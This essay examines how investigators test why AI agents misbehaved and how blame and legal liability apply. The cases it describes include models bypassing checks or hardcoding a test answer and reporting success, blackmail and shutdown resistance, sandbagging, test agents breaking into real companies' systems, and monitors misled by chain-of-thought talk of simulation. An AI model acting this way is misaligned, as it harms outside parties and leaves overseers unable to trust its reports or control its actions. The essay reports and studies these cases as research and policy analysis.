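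In 70 of the 83 episodes where it cheated, Kimi explained the conflict to the user and asked for a correction to the test. Gemini never explained the conflict. In one task, it added a line that returned the expected answer for that exact test, then reported that all tests had passed. Kimi's openness is evidence that it usually wasn't trying to deceive anyone. Gemini's silence could mean that it was trying to deceive the user or that it didn't treat the conflict as worth mentioning.

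Some methods examine a model's internal activity rather than the text it produces. Anthropic uses natural language autoencoders, which turn this activity into a written description, and a "template lens", which measures how closely the activity resembles what usually precedes a particular word. The autoencoders can produce false descriptions, and the template lens only gives scores for single words. Anthropic puts more weight on a finding when the two methods agree. It still trusts the model's chain of thought and its answers to follow-up questions most, because researchers have more experience interpreting them.

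### Kimi K2 Thinking and the tedious job

*Model Incrimination* combines several of these methods. Its researchers built six settings in which models behaved suspiciously. In each, they read the chain of thought for possible explanations, worked out what each explanation predicted, and changed the setting to test the prediction.

In one setting, Kimi K2 Thinking had to add an automatic check to a software library and then save a small file. The check looked for type errors, which are places where code uses the wrong kind of data. The library already contained many, so the check blocked the model from saving its file. The model could either fix every error or violate its instructions by bypassing the check. It bypassed the check in 13% of runs, often after remarking that fixing the errors would be a lot of work.

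The researchers first tested whether the model was avoiding work or had misunderstood the job:

- If it was avoiding work, it should take the shortcut less often when there were fewer errors to fix. The rate fell smoothly as the number of errors fell.
- If it mistakenly thought it should leave the errors alone, it should sometimes recommend this when asked about the situation in the third person. It never did.

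The investigators concluded that the shortcut was intentional. "Laziness" here means only a tendency to choose the option that takes less effort, and does not imply that the model finds work unpleasant. The second result is weaker than the first because what models advise can differ from what they do.

The researchers then tested whether the model knew that the user would object. They let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would examine. Only a broad review would reveal the shortcut. If the model wanted to hide the shortcut, it should have chosen a narrow review more often after cheating than after fixing the errors, but it didn't.

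The researchers concluded that the model really was lazy, but they found no substantial evidence of misalignment. They are cautious about the second finding because the model may have suspected a test, failed to see what the choice of review meant, or known that the user would object but been unwilling to cover its tracks. A control could reduce this uncertainty. If a model explicitly told to conceal its shortcut also failed to choose the narrow review, that would show that the test could not detect concealment.

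### Suspicious conduct with an ordinary cause

The Alignment Forum post lists ten cases in which alarming behaviour had a less alarming explanation. In one, models solving mathematics problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, despite instructions to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation, but Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that the models were unsure whether to finish the problems or obey the shutdown instruction. The models stopped resisting when the prompt made clear that the shutdown instruction took priority, even though a model determined to survive would still have had a reason to resist.

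In another case, models facing deletion blackmailed people. The prompt had told them to consider what their situation implied for their "ability to continue pursuing your goals". When Hopman and colleagues removed this instruction, the blackmail rate for Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 86% to 18%. Macar and colleagues found that sentences about self-preservation in the models' reasoning had almost no effect on how often they blackmailed someone.

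These results weaken the claim that a strong survival drive caused the blackmail. The behaviour is still harmful, since the model blackmailed someone in nearly one in five runs without the instruction. The instruction could also have activated a motive that the model already had. Removing the instruction shows that it was a trigger, but doesn't establish whether that motive existed.

Another of the ten verdicts seems too generous. Kimi K2 Thinking had to write a prompt to help a weaker model solve mathematics problems in general, but it often included the answers to the practice problems. It stopped when the researchers made it note after every turn whether it was at risk of doing this. The post takes this as evidence of poor judgement rather than deliberate cheating. But a model that was cheating deliberately might also stop if it had to report on itself. Telling some copies that nobody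 would read the notes could help separate the two explanations.

The post's examples were chosen to show that bad conduct often has innocent causes, so they aren't evidence of how common such causes are. They do support a wider criticism of research on scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals that a system's principals don't share. Much of this research uses stress tests that give a system a goal along with a threat of shutdown or a chance to escape oversight. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* warns that the results are easy to misread as evidence about ordinary use. Summerfield and colleagues went further in 2025 and compared the field with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. They argued that the ape researchers had relied too much on anecdotes, attributed human traits too readily and lacked a strong theory, and that research on scheming risked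 the same mistakes.

Model forensics addresses part of this criticism by using rates and controls instead of striking transcripts. It does less to address the complaint about theory, because researchers still disagree about what it would mean for a model to have a motive.

### The dispute over o3

Investigators need to test an innocent explanation as thoroughly as a sinister one, as a disagreement about OpenAI's o3 shows. Aditya and Gerson also studied sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. According to a document in their version, if the model scored above 50% in arithmetic, its developers would not deploy it and would remove its knowledge of the subject. Both o3 and another model, DeepSeek R1, sometimes gave wrong answers on purpose.

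The researchers suspected that the models took the document as a hint that the user wanted a low score, so they made the document less confusing without telling the models to do their best. One edit added a note that the developers were removing the threshold from the document because models shouldn't see it during testing. Both models stopped sandbagging, and the researchers wrote that confusion fully explained why they had done it.

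A researcher who had worked on an earlier study of o3 objected. In that study, o3 had sandbagged when a high score would prevent its deployment or make it lose knowledge, but not when a high score had other consequences. If o3 was merely reading the document as an instruction, the other consequences should have had a similar effect. Aditya and Gerson's side replied that the user's prompt had mentioned deployment, so only a threat to deployment conflicted with the prompt and caused confusion. The researcher then produced results for prompts that didn't mention deployment. With many of these prompts, o3 still sandbagged when a high score threatened its deployment or knowledge, but not in the control conditions.

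The team accepted that this answered their objection and said they regretted stating their conclusion so strongly. They still considered their edits evidence that o3 was confused. The critic claimed only that avoiding the consequences explained some of the sandbagging. These positions are compatible, because o3 could have been confused in some runs and avoiding the consequences in others.

The dispute shows that investigators can't identify a behaviour's cause just by making it disappear. A clearer document might remove a misunderstanding, but it might also give a model with a hidden aim one more reason to comply. The critic expected some combination of edits to stop almost any misbehaviour. A good test of the confusion theory therefore also needs conditions in which a confused model would keep sandbagging but one sandbagging to avoid the consequences would stop.

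### Anthropic's four incidents

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests of hacking ability. It found a fourth in August. In each test, a model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected. The prompts did not specify which systems were in scope for the exercise. The seven runs involved each lasted about 10 to 34 hours, and each model worked alone.

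| Model | What it did | How it described its surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then used credentials from one of them to enter a company's database | Simulated |
| Internal research model | Lost contact with its target and broke into an unrelated system nearby | A replica of the internet, until it recognised a real company |
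| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took and altered user records at a company with almost the same name as the fictional target | Real, but part of the exercise |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke its own target by accident, then entered a third party's system and read personal information | Part of the exercise |

In its July report, Anthropic called the first three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that runs a test.) The models had written that they were in a simulation or an authorised exercise, and Anthropic largely believed them. In September, after more experiments, it concluded that the incidents involved two kinds of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that favour carrying on. The other was recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could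 cause harm. Anthropic acknowledged that it should not have made strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what they said they believed.

The case against Mythos 5 is the strongest. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the outputs it had received, one at a time and without the earlier context. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be from real systems, whereas during the incident the model had clearly identified evidence as real in about 1% of its actions.

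Part of this gap is reasonable, because the model in the incident had been told that it had no internet access and the copies had not. Someone who trusts that statement should need more evidence to conclude that a website is real. The comparison shows that context changed the model's judgement, but not how much of the change was unreasonable. A fairer comparison would give the copies the original instructions but leave out the model's own earlier actions.

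The replays are more informative. Anthropic returned to the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the software, and added evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But the model took actions outside the test environment in about 45% of replays, with or without the added evidence.

The model did take some account of whether the system was real. When Anthropic added a line stating unambiguously that the system was live and on the public internet, the model never published the software by the original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to publish it. It seems to have needed near-certainty that the system was real before it would stop. That fits recklessness better than an innocent mistake or a wish to harm outsiders.

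The model's own recent activity also seems to have mattered. A reminder to interact only with the systems named in the task stopped the model in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing in its context, but in only 40% when three of the model's turns came after the reminder. Anthropic found the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied in depth.

The model's answers to follow-up questions were less consistent. Shortly after committing to its plan, it acknowledged a possible real-world effect in up to 88% of answers, but by the time it published the software, it almost never did. It also acknowledged possible harm more often when told that the operators wouldn't read its answer (27% against 13%). When it admitted some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited what it was doing in only 7%.

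The evidence from inside the model is weak. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model called its surroundings simulated, the autoencoder's description indicated that they were real. Other descriptions suggested that the model was "building a justification for continuing". As Anthropic notes, this phrase may just describe the text, because the model was writing an argument for its view.

The internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real before wrongly deciding that it was a replica. It later recognised a real company and stopped. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. When Anthropic replaced the company's name with a fictional one, the model never backed off. The evidence of a real company therefore did influence the model, but only slightly, and the original run may have ended well by luck rather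 than good judgement.

Anthropic also ran replays with instructions that allowed the model to end a broken task without penalty. In every one, it gave up soon after its target disappeared. This suggests that it attacked other systems because it was trying to complete an impossible task, not because it had a lasting interest in attacking them. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to abandon its task eight times, but a fault in the harness stopped it from doing so. Anthropic has examined that incident less closely.

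Opus 4.7 had already identified its target as a real company, but it wrongly treated the company as part of the exercise, and so as a permitted target, because the company's site was reachable from the test network and the names matched. Adding a record showing that the company had existed for years therefore had little effect. Opus 4.7 interacted with the site in 69% of replays without the record and 67% with it. A notice on the site that access was not permitted cut this to 23%, mostly reading rather than attacking, and a note from the operator cut it to zero.

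Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 both attacked real organisations to finish a test, but different changes stopped them. An investigator with only the logs would probably have explained both attacks the same way. A clear statement of scope might have prevented Opus 4.7's attack, but with Mythos 5 it might have stopped working within a few turns.

### Replication and training

Seven runs are too few to show how a model usually behaves, so Anthropic built simulated versions of the incidents. In the simulation closest to the original tests, the model could solve the task only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious software or deceiving a person, in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs.

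The difference between the models is more reliable than the percentages. An automated auditor was trying to provoke misconduct, which probably raised all the rates. In every harmful run, the model had also expressed the belief that at least part of the situation was fake. The whole scenario was simulated, so this belief was more justified than in the incidents. A model that attacks a fake company might not attack a real one, but the incidents show why that isn't a safe assumption.

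Anthropic also looked for a cause in training. It found no single cause, but it had removed from the final version of Mythos 5's training some tasks that rewarded models for accepting failure when a task was impossible. It later compared the final model with a version trained on more tasks designed to teach appropriate boundaries. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, that version averaged about 2.8 and the final model about 4.1. Anthropic now considers removing the tasks about accepting failure a mistake. The comparison is evidence about what made the tendency stronger, not about why the model took a particular step.

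The biased reasoning also affected Anthropic's monitoring. One of its automated monitors, which reads the chain of thought, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident because the model's talk of a simulation led it to conclude that nothing was at risk. When Anthropic hid the chain of thought and showed the monitor only what the model did and received, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. A human investigator could do a similar check by assessing the actions before reading the model's explanation.

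Most of this evidence comes from the company that built the models. Anthropic commissioned METR to investigate independently, with access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Their initial agreement was for eight weeks, with an option to extend. Lemieux and Abouzeid, whose records run to the end of September, list the review as under way.

### Which readings the methods can test

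The methods test some readings of "on its own" much better than others. The transcript of the Mythos 5 incident shows that the model acted without human input between steps, so its actions were unsupervised. Investigators can establish that without experimenting on the model.

Whether the actions were uninstructed or unauthorised depends mainly on what people told the model. Replays can show whether a model would respect a limit, but investigators need other evidence to find out whether anyone set one. Anthropic isn't sure whether the challenge's designers intended participants to publish a malicious package inside the simulation. If they did, the method was close to what the task called for, and only its use on the real internet was clearly outside what anyone wanted.

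To find out whether behaviour was emergent, investigators need evidence about what the developer intended and how it trained the system. Anthropic's comparison of two versions of Mythos 5 is useful for this, and few outsiders could have made it. Replaying the incident alone would have shown the tendency but not where it came from.

Edited replays are most useful for testing what the system intended. They support the conclusion that Mythos 5 published the software to complete its exercise. They are less clear about whether it knew it was harming real organisations. Mythos 5 changed its answers under questioning, and the internal evidence is inconclusive.

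The hardest explanation to test is that the system had a goal of its own. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in any of the four incidents. Mythos 5 did tend to push past limits in other kinds of simulated work, including ordinary software engineering, where it tried to get out of its test environment in 59% of runs. But an agent can have a lasting tendency to do this for the sake of whatever task it has, without any goal that persists across tasks.

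Even after many experiments, more than one motive can still explain a model's behavior. For example, a motive to finish the task and a motive to get a high score will usually lead to the same behavior. To tell them apart, an investigator could offer a high score for unfinished work, or no score for finished work. Other pairs of motives may lead to the same behavior in every situation that anyone can set up. An investigator should then report both motives and say whether they would require different fixes.

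This problem could get worse as models become more capable. A system hiding a goal would have reason to act on it mainly where its conduct could pass for a mistake, and it might behave well whenever it recognised a test. Investigators who found no concealment would then have only weak evidence that there was none, especially if they had never shown that their tests could detect a model known to be hiding something.

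## What follows for blame and liability

When a company says that its agent acted on its own, it may be explaining what happened or excusing itself. The excuse relies on the assumption that people are less responsible for a harm if a system chose to cause it. In experiments, people apply this assumption much more to users than to developers. California bars defendants in civil cases from using the simplest form of the excuse, but they can still argue that they couldn't have foreseen the harm.

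### How people assign blame

Carro and Lagnado gave British and American participants short stories about an AI system that hacks accounts at a fictional bank. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how far each party caused the losses, how much blame it deserved and how well it could have foreseen the outcome. They rated each party separately, so a participant could give both the user and the AI 100.

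In the first experiment, a user asks a widely available AI system to "generate money quickly", and the system decides that hacking is the best way. The 50 participants rated how much each caused the losses, with averages of 80 for the AI and 42 for the user. The average blame ratings were 78 for the AI and 45 for the user.

The second experiment, with about 160 participants, varied how much the AI decided for itself.

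| Story | Cause: AI / user | Blame: AI / user |
|---|---|---|
| The user orders the hacking | 62 / 82 | 47 / 87 |
| The user asks for money and the AI chooses hacking | 80 / 51 | 74 / 50 |
| The AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 78 / 48 | 73 / 49 |

The ratings changed a lot when the AI chose the means, but did not change significantly further when it also chose the goal. Each story had only about 50 readers, so the experiment could have missed a small difference. If people judge the audit-log story the same way, they will blame the administrator much more for the scheduled purge than for the shortcut, but about equally for the shortcut and the cover-up.

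In the last of the three stories, the user only tells the AI about his political plans and his wish to fund a campaign. Participants still gave him a blame rating of 49, about the same as the user who had asked for money. They may have wanted to hold a person responsible, and he was the only person they could rate.

Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and the human did the hacking. A human who hacked the bank on the AI's orders was rated 87 for blame, while an AI that followed the same order from a human was rated 47. Participants apparently accepted obedience as an excuse much more readily for an AI than for a person. Carro and Lagnado suggest this is because people seem freer to refuse. When the instruction was only to make money, a human who chose hacking was rated 94 for blame, and an AI that made the same choice was rated 74.

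Another experiment added the developer to the scenario. In the version where the user orders the hacking, the developer's tests had shown that the AI could suggest attacks on banks, but it released the AI anyway to beat its competitors. Participants rated the developer's causal role at 78, compared with 86 for the user and 54 for the AI. They thought the developer was in the best position to foresee the harm.

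In the version where the AI chose to hack, the developer had failed to test it properly, and participants rated the developer and the AI as similarly causal. They rated the user 38 for cause, down from 51 in the story without a developer, even though this user had also gone shopping and left the AI unsupervised. Ratings of the AI hardly changed.

The AI's choice of means reduced the user's share of the responsibility, but the developer's share was similar in both versions. However, the stories spelled out what the developer had done wrong, and someone reading a news report that mentions only the agent doesn't have that information.

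How a story describes the system can also affect how people judge the user. In the last experiment, a language model planned the hacking and a separate tool carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, his rating for cause was 25, about half his rating when the AI was a single system, even though he had done the same thing in both cases. An incident report that describes an agent as a set of interacting components could therefore make the person who started it seem less responsible.

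These results describe people's opinions about fictional cases with settled facts, and those opinions can be wrong. The results still matter for liability because, as Carro and Lagnado note, legal decisions about causation often rest on common sense.

### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argued that learning machines undermine the usual practice of holding a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible for what it does. He thought they couldn't be responsible for behaviour they couldn't predict. Society would have to either stop using such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept that sometimes nobody is responsible.

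Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that if an autonomous weapon chose its own target and committed what would otherwise be a war crime, it would be unfair to blame the programmer or the commanding officer. He added that blaming the weapon would make no sense either, because nobody can punish a machine that doesn't suffer.

Together, the arguments look like this:

1. It is unfair to blame people for harm that they could neither control nor foresee.
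2. Learning systems sometimes cause such harm.
3. It makes no sense to blame the systems themselves.
4. So learning systems sometimes cause harm for which nobody is to blame.

When nobody is to blame for harm caused by an AI agent, the lack of blame seems more troubling than it does for a lightning strike, because the harm resembles something a person would be blamed for doing.

"Foresee" can mean foreseeing a particular event or a kind of event. Someone who leaves a tiger's cage open can't foresee whom the tiger will bite, but can foresee that it may bite someone. The first premise is plausible only if it means that people couldn't have foreseen harm of that kind. The second is clearly true only of particular events, such as the deletion of one folder by one badly written command. The argument works only if both premises use the word in the same sense.

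There could still be a gap when a system causes a new kind of harm. The Alibaba team says it didn't foresee its agent mining cryptocurrency, and that may have been reasonable at the time. A developer who trained a similar agent today would have less of an excuse, because the team published what happened.

People can also be responsible for giving up control. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a pedestrian but could have decided not to drive. *Computing and Moral Responsibility* summarises Matthias's view that the less people can control or intervene in what a technology does, the less we can reasonably hold them responsible. Without an exception for people who chose to give up control, a company could reduce its responsibility by removing the stop button.

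Defenders of the responsibility gap can reply that giving up control is sometimes reasonable. An administrator might test an agent carefully, restrict its permissions and keep a backup, and still lose something because of a fault that nobody could have expected. Blaming that administrator would be unfair. But a gap of this kind covers far fewer cases than one that exists whenever a system learns.

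**Blaming the system.** Daniel Tigard (2021) denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He argues that holding someone responsible involves several practices, including asking for reasons, criticising and correcting, and that some of these can apply to an AI system. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, connect the dispute to an older one about reactive attitudes, such as resentment and gratitude. Blaming software seems misplaced if blame is essentially a kind of resentment, but if blame is mainly meant to improve future conduct, retraining a model does much the same thing.

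Retraining an agent doesn't compensate the people it harmed. Even if Tigard is right that we can hold a system responsible in some ways, a person or an organisation still has to pay for the damage.

**Whether a gap would matter.** Peter Königs (2022) asks people who believe in a responsibility gap to explain more precisely when it occurs and why it would be bad. The law already makes some people pay for harm without proof that they were at fault, as when a wild animal injures someone and its keeper is typically liable. If similar rules compensated the victims of AI agents and gave developers a reason to be careful, having no one to blame might matter less. This argument is more convincing for lost files than for a death, after which the victim's family may want someone to answer for what happened as well as pay for it.

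*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, by Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, divides the responsibility gap into four kinds of problem. The table applies these to the audit logs.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone it would be fair to blame | Everyone took reasonable care, but the agent still deleted the logs |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain and justify what happened to those affected | Nobody can tell the company's clients why the agent chose that folder |
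| Public accountability | An official who can explain the event to the public | A city council used the agent and can't explain the loss to residents |
| Active responsibility | Someone who knows that preventing the harm is their job | The administrator and the developer each assumed that the other had protected the folder |

The gaps don't always occur together. In the last example, both the administrator and the developer may be to blame. Investigators can close the second and third gaps by finding out why the agent acted, without identifying anyone who deserves blame.

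Lemieux and Abouzeid focus on active responsibility, the task of preventing future incidents, which they assign to developers, evaluation partners, operators and platforms. They keep this separate from blame and legal liability, so a company can decide who will protect the audit folder next time before anyone settles whether the agent meant to delete it.

Others would change the vocabulary further. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the current concept defective and replaces it with "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". *Responsibility assignment won’t solve the moral issues of artificial intelligence* (2022) doubts that "responsibility" is a good tool for analysing these cases, because the word hides moral distinctions. It is too vague for an incident report, where "nobody was responsible" could mean that nobody deserves blame, that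 nobody can explain what happened or that nobody was in charge.

### The dispute over "rogue" AI

Some critics think that calling an agent "rogue" helps the company that built it. Eryk Salvaggio argues this in *Models Don't Go Rogue*, a Cybernetic Forests essay on the attack on Hugging Face. By his account, OpenAI turned off the models' safety mechanisms, gave them impossible tasks with no way to quit, left them a route to the internet through the software store, and failed to monitor the run. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed. Salvaggio calls an account that leaves out the decisions people made a "system from nowhere".

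In *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, Higgins (2026) objects to calling an agent rogue because the word implies that it independently decided to do something prohibited. He discusses incidents in which OpenAI's agents accessed outside databases, including government ones, after failing to complete their assigned tasks. He sees no sign that OpenAI had prohibited this, and concludes that calling the agents rogue gives the company a way to avoid responsibility.

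Higgins's evidence for this is weak. He relies partly on a statement by OpenAI's chief executive that the company was reviewing its agents' use of the internet, which doesn't establish what the agents had been told. The lack of an explicit ban isn't permission either, since under the reasonable-person standard a request for public data doesn't extend to breaking into a database.

The Hugging Face case fits Higgins's own definition of "rogue" better than he allows, because an agent recognized a limit, at least in its written reasoning, and went past it. The task instructions permitted the use of only one specified flaw. Salvaggio's essay quotes this agent, which called the attack "outside intended scope", noted that its task was impossible and that its peers were taking part, and decided to continue.

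But the critics don't need to show that the agents obeyed every rule. Suppose a landlord knows there have been burglaries in the building but leaves the front door's lock broken, and a burglar steals a tenant's computer. The burglar intended the theft, and the landlord was negligent. The second Restatement of Torts sets out the American tort rule for such cases. If a person's conduct is careless because someone else is likely to act in a certain way, that act doesn't free the careless person from liability, even if it is a crime.

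If a burglar's free choice doesn't excuse the landlord, a model's choice is a poor excuse for the company that trained it and started the run. The comparison isn't exact, because an AI agent is not a third party in law. Evidence that a model knowingly breaks limits can strengthen the case against its developer, if the developer had that evidence beforehand and didn't take precautions.

Denying that agents act for purposes can also lead a company to choose the wrong fix. Salvaggio, who compares a language model to a pinball machine for words, wants engineers to pay more attention to how its parts interact. That is good advice, but a company that looked only at permissions and monitoring might miss a trained tendency to rationalise, like the one Anthropic found in Mythos 5.

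The critics have a stronger case when they object to what reports leave out. Participants in Carro and Lagnado's experiment held the developer responsible when they knew what the developer had done. A report on the Hugging Face attack can include both the fact that the agents were trying to find out how a test was scored and the fact that OpenAI gave them impossible tasks and failed to contain them.

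### California's bar on the autonomy defence

In a California civil case over harm allegedly caused by AI, a defendant who developed, modified or used the AI may not argue that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". AB 316 added this rule to the state's Civil Code as section 1714.46. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts, which calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". The law is meant to ensure accountability when AI causes harm, according to *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), from the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell.

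The section doesn't define "autonomously" and says only that AI systems vary in their level of autonomy. A defendant might use the word to mean that nobody supervised the agent, that nobody asked for the deletion, or that the agent had a goal of its own. The bar presumably covers all three meanings, since the section makes no exception for any of them.

Under AB 316, a defendant isn't automatically liable when its AI causes harm, because the plaintiff still has to prove the rest of the case. In a negligence claim, that includes showing that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. An analysis for the California Legislature lists the existing rule that people are responsible for injuries caused by their lack of "ordinary care or skill". Baker Botts writes that accountability shifts to those who built, modified or deployed the system, which is right in the sense that they can't blame the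 AI instead, though they can still win the case.

The law also preserves other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of "any other person or entity". Lawmakers amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify this. If a client sues the company over the lost audit logs, the company can't argue that the agent deleted them autonomously, but it can argue that the client would have suffered the same loss anyway, that nobody could have expected such a deletion or that the developer was mostly at fault.

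Under AB 316, an agent's choice alone is no defence, but a company may still argue that it couldn't have foreseen the loss. These two arguments can be close, because a defendant may use the same evidence for both. For example, the company may say it couldn't have foreseen the loss because nobody had asked for or intended what the agent did. A court will have to separate what the agent chose from what the company had reason to expect, although an unusual choice may be relevant to what the company could have expected.

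A defendant might also try to assign part of the fault to the agent by calling it an "entity". That would largely restore the defence the law removed, and it would make little practical sense because an agent has no money to pay damages.

### Moffatt v Air Canada

A Canadian tribunal had already considered a similar excuse in *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024). After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot said that passengers could apply for the discount after buying a ticket. It linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow passengers to apply after they had travelled.

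Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information given by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

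The decision doesn't bind other courts, and giving a customer wrong information is much simpler than breaking into a network. But its reasoning didn't depend on why the chatbot gave that answer. A faulty script or a habit learned in training would have led to the same result, because the airline had put the chatbot on its website for customers to rely on.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. AB 316 limits what defendants can argue but gives nobody a new right to sue, so the state used older laws. One of its two main claims is under the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unfair, unlawful and fraudulent business practices (Lecher, *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI*, 2026). The other is that OpenAI is a public nuisance. The state wants a judge to order the company to change its practices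 and give up any profits from them (Associated Press, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). It is also seeking civil penalties.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accepts that hundreds of autonomous agents carried out the attack. It dismisses talk of "rogue" systems as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The state alleges that OpenAI knew its models could behave destructively and deceptively to complete tasks, removed their protections and tested them in an environment they could escape. At a press conference, Attorney General Rob Bonta rejected the idea that "we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*, Wall Street Journal).

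These are allegations, and the case is at an early stage. The state also alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs, in the weeks before the attack, that its agents had escaped and were misusing other parties' resources. Whether OpenAI ignored the signs or missed them is important, because if employees saw them and carried on, OpenAI knew about the danger. If nobody saw them, the question is whether a careful company would have noticed.

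According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That number may support an order for stricter controls. But only the incidents that OpenAI knew about, or should have known about, before July can help show that the Hugging Face attack was foreseeable. OpenAI's August statement that its models could exploit weaknesses across several computer systems without sufficient safeguards has the same limit, because the company made it after seeing them do so.

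OpenAI says it has since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. This may be a fair complaint about whom the state chose to sue, but it could weaken OpenAI's defence, because a danger that every major lab had identified before July would be easier to foresee.

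The state's claim that OpenAI misled the public depends even less on what the agents were trying to do. According to the complaint, OpenAI had said it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight. A court could decide whether that was true by examining the company's policies, its monitoring records and the design of the test environment.

### When the agent's reasons still matter

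Suppose the audit logs contained records that a client needed, and the client sues both the company and the developer in California. AB 316 would prevent either from using the agent's autonomy as a defense. The court would look for faults in what each had done, and those faults differ between the five versions of the story.

| Version | Possible fault of the company | Possible fault of the developer |
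|---|---|---|
| Scheduled purge | Ordered the deletion without checking for a backup | Probably none |
| Dropped rule | Relied on a written instruction to protect the folder | Trained the agent to delete unopened files without asking |
| Stray command | Let the agent delete files outside the temporary folder | Rewarded speed without testing for careless commands |
| Shortcut | Left the agent alone with the only copy of the logs | Rewarded freed space without penalising irreplaceable losses |
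| Cover-up | Kept using the agent after it broke rules, if the company knew | Released the model without testing whether it hid its conduct |

Lack of supervision is no excuse in any of these cases, and may itself be the fault. Whether the deletion was uninstructed or unauthorised still matters, because it helps the court divide fault between the company and the developer. In the scheduled purge, for example, the developer can point to an explicit order from the company's administrator.

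Whether the behaviour was emergent matters mainly for foreseeability. A developer that didn't intend the behaviour, and didn't find it despite careful testing, can reasonably argue that it couldn't have known. If its tests had revealed the behaviour, the lack of intention would be a much weaker defence.

The same evidence could affect punitive damages, which punish the defendant rather than compensate the victim. In California, a plaintiff generally has to prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence. Malice can include wilful and conscious disregard for other people's safety. If the defendant is a company, the plaintiff usually has to connect the misconduct to an officer, director or managing agent. An AI agent's goal of hiding its record would not count as malice by the company, but a director's decision to release the agent despite knowing about that goal might.

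The agent's purpose could matter more directly if courts extended the rules on employees to AI agents, since those rules sometimes depend on whether a worker was serving the employer. Where that purpose came from matters less. A court might accept the manipulation argument and conclude that a model doesn't own its goals, but that would be no reason to excuse the company that trained it.

The agent's reasons matter most when a court orders changes, as California is asking a court to do with OpenAI. The complaint says the state needs to understand what went wrong to determine "appropriate fixes". For example, an order to give agents a way out of impossible tasks might be enough if they attack other systems only when stuck, but not if they do so whenever it helps them earn a reward.
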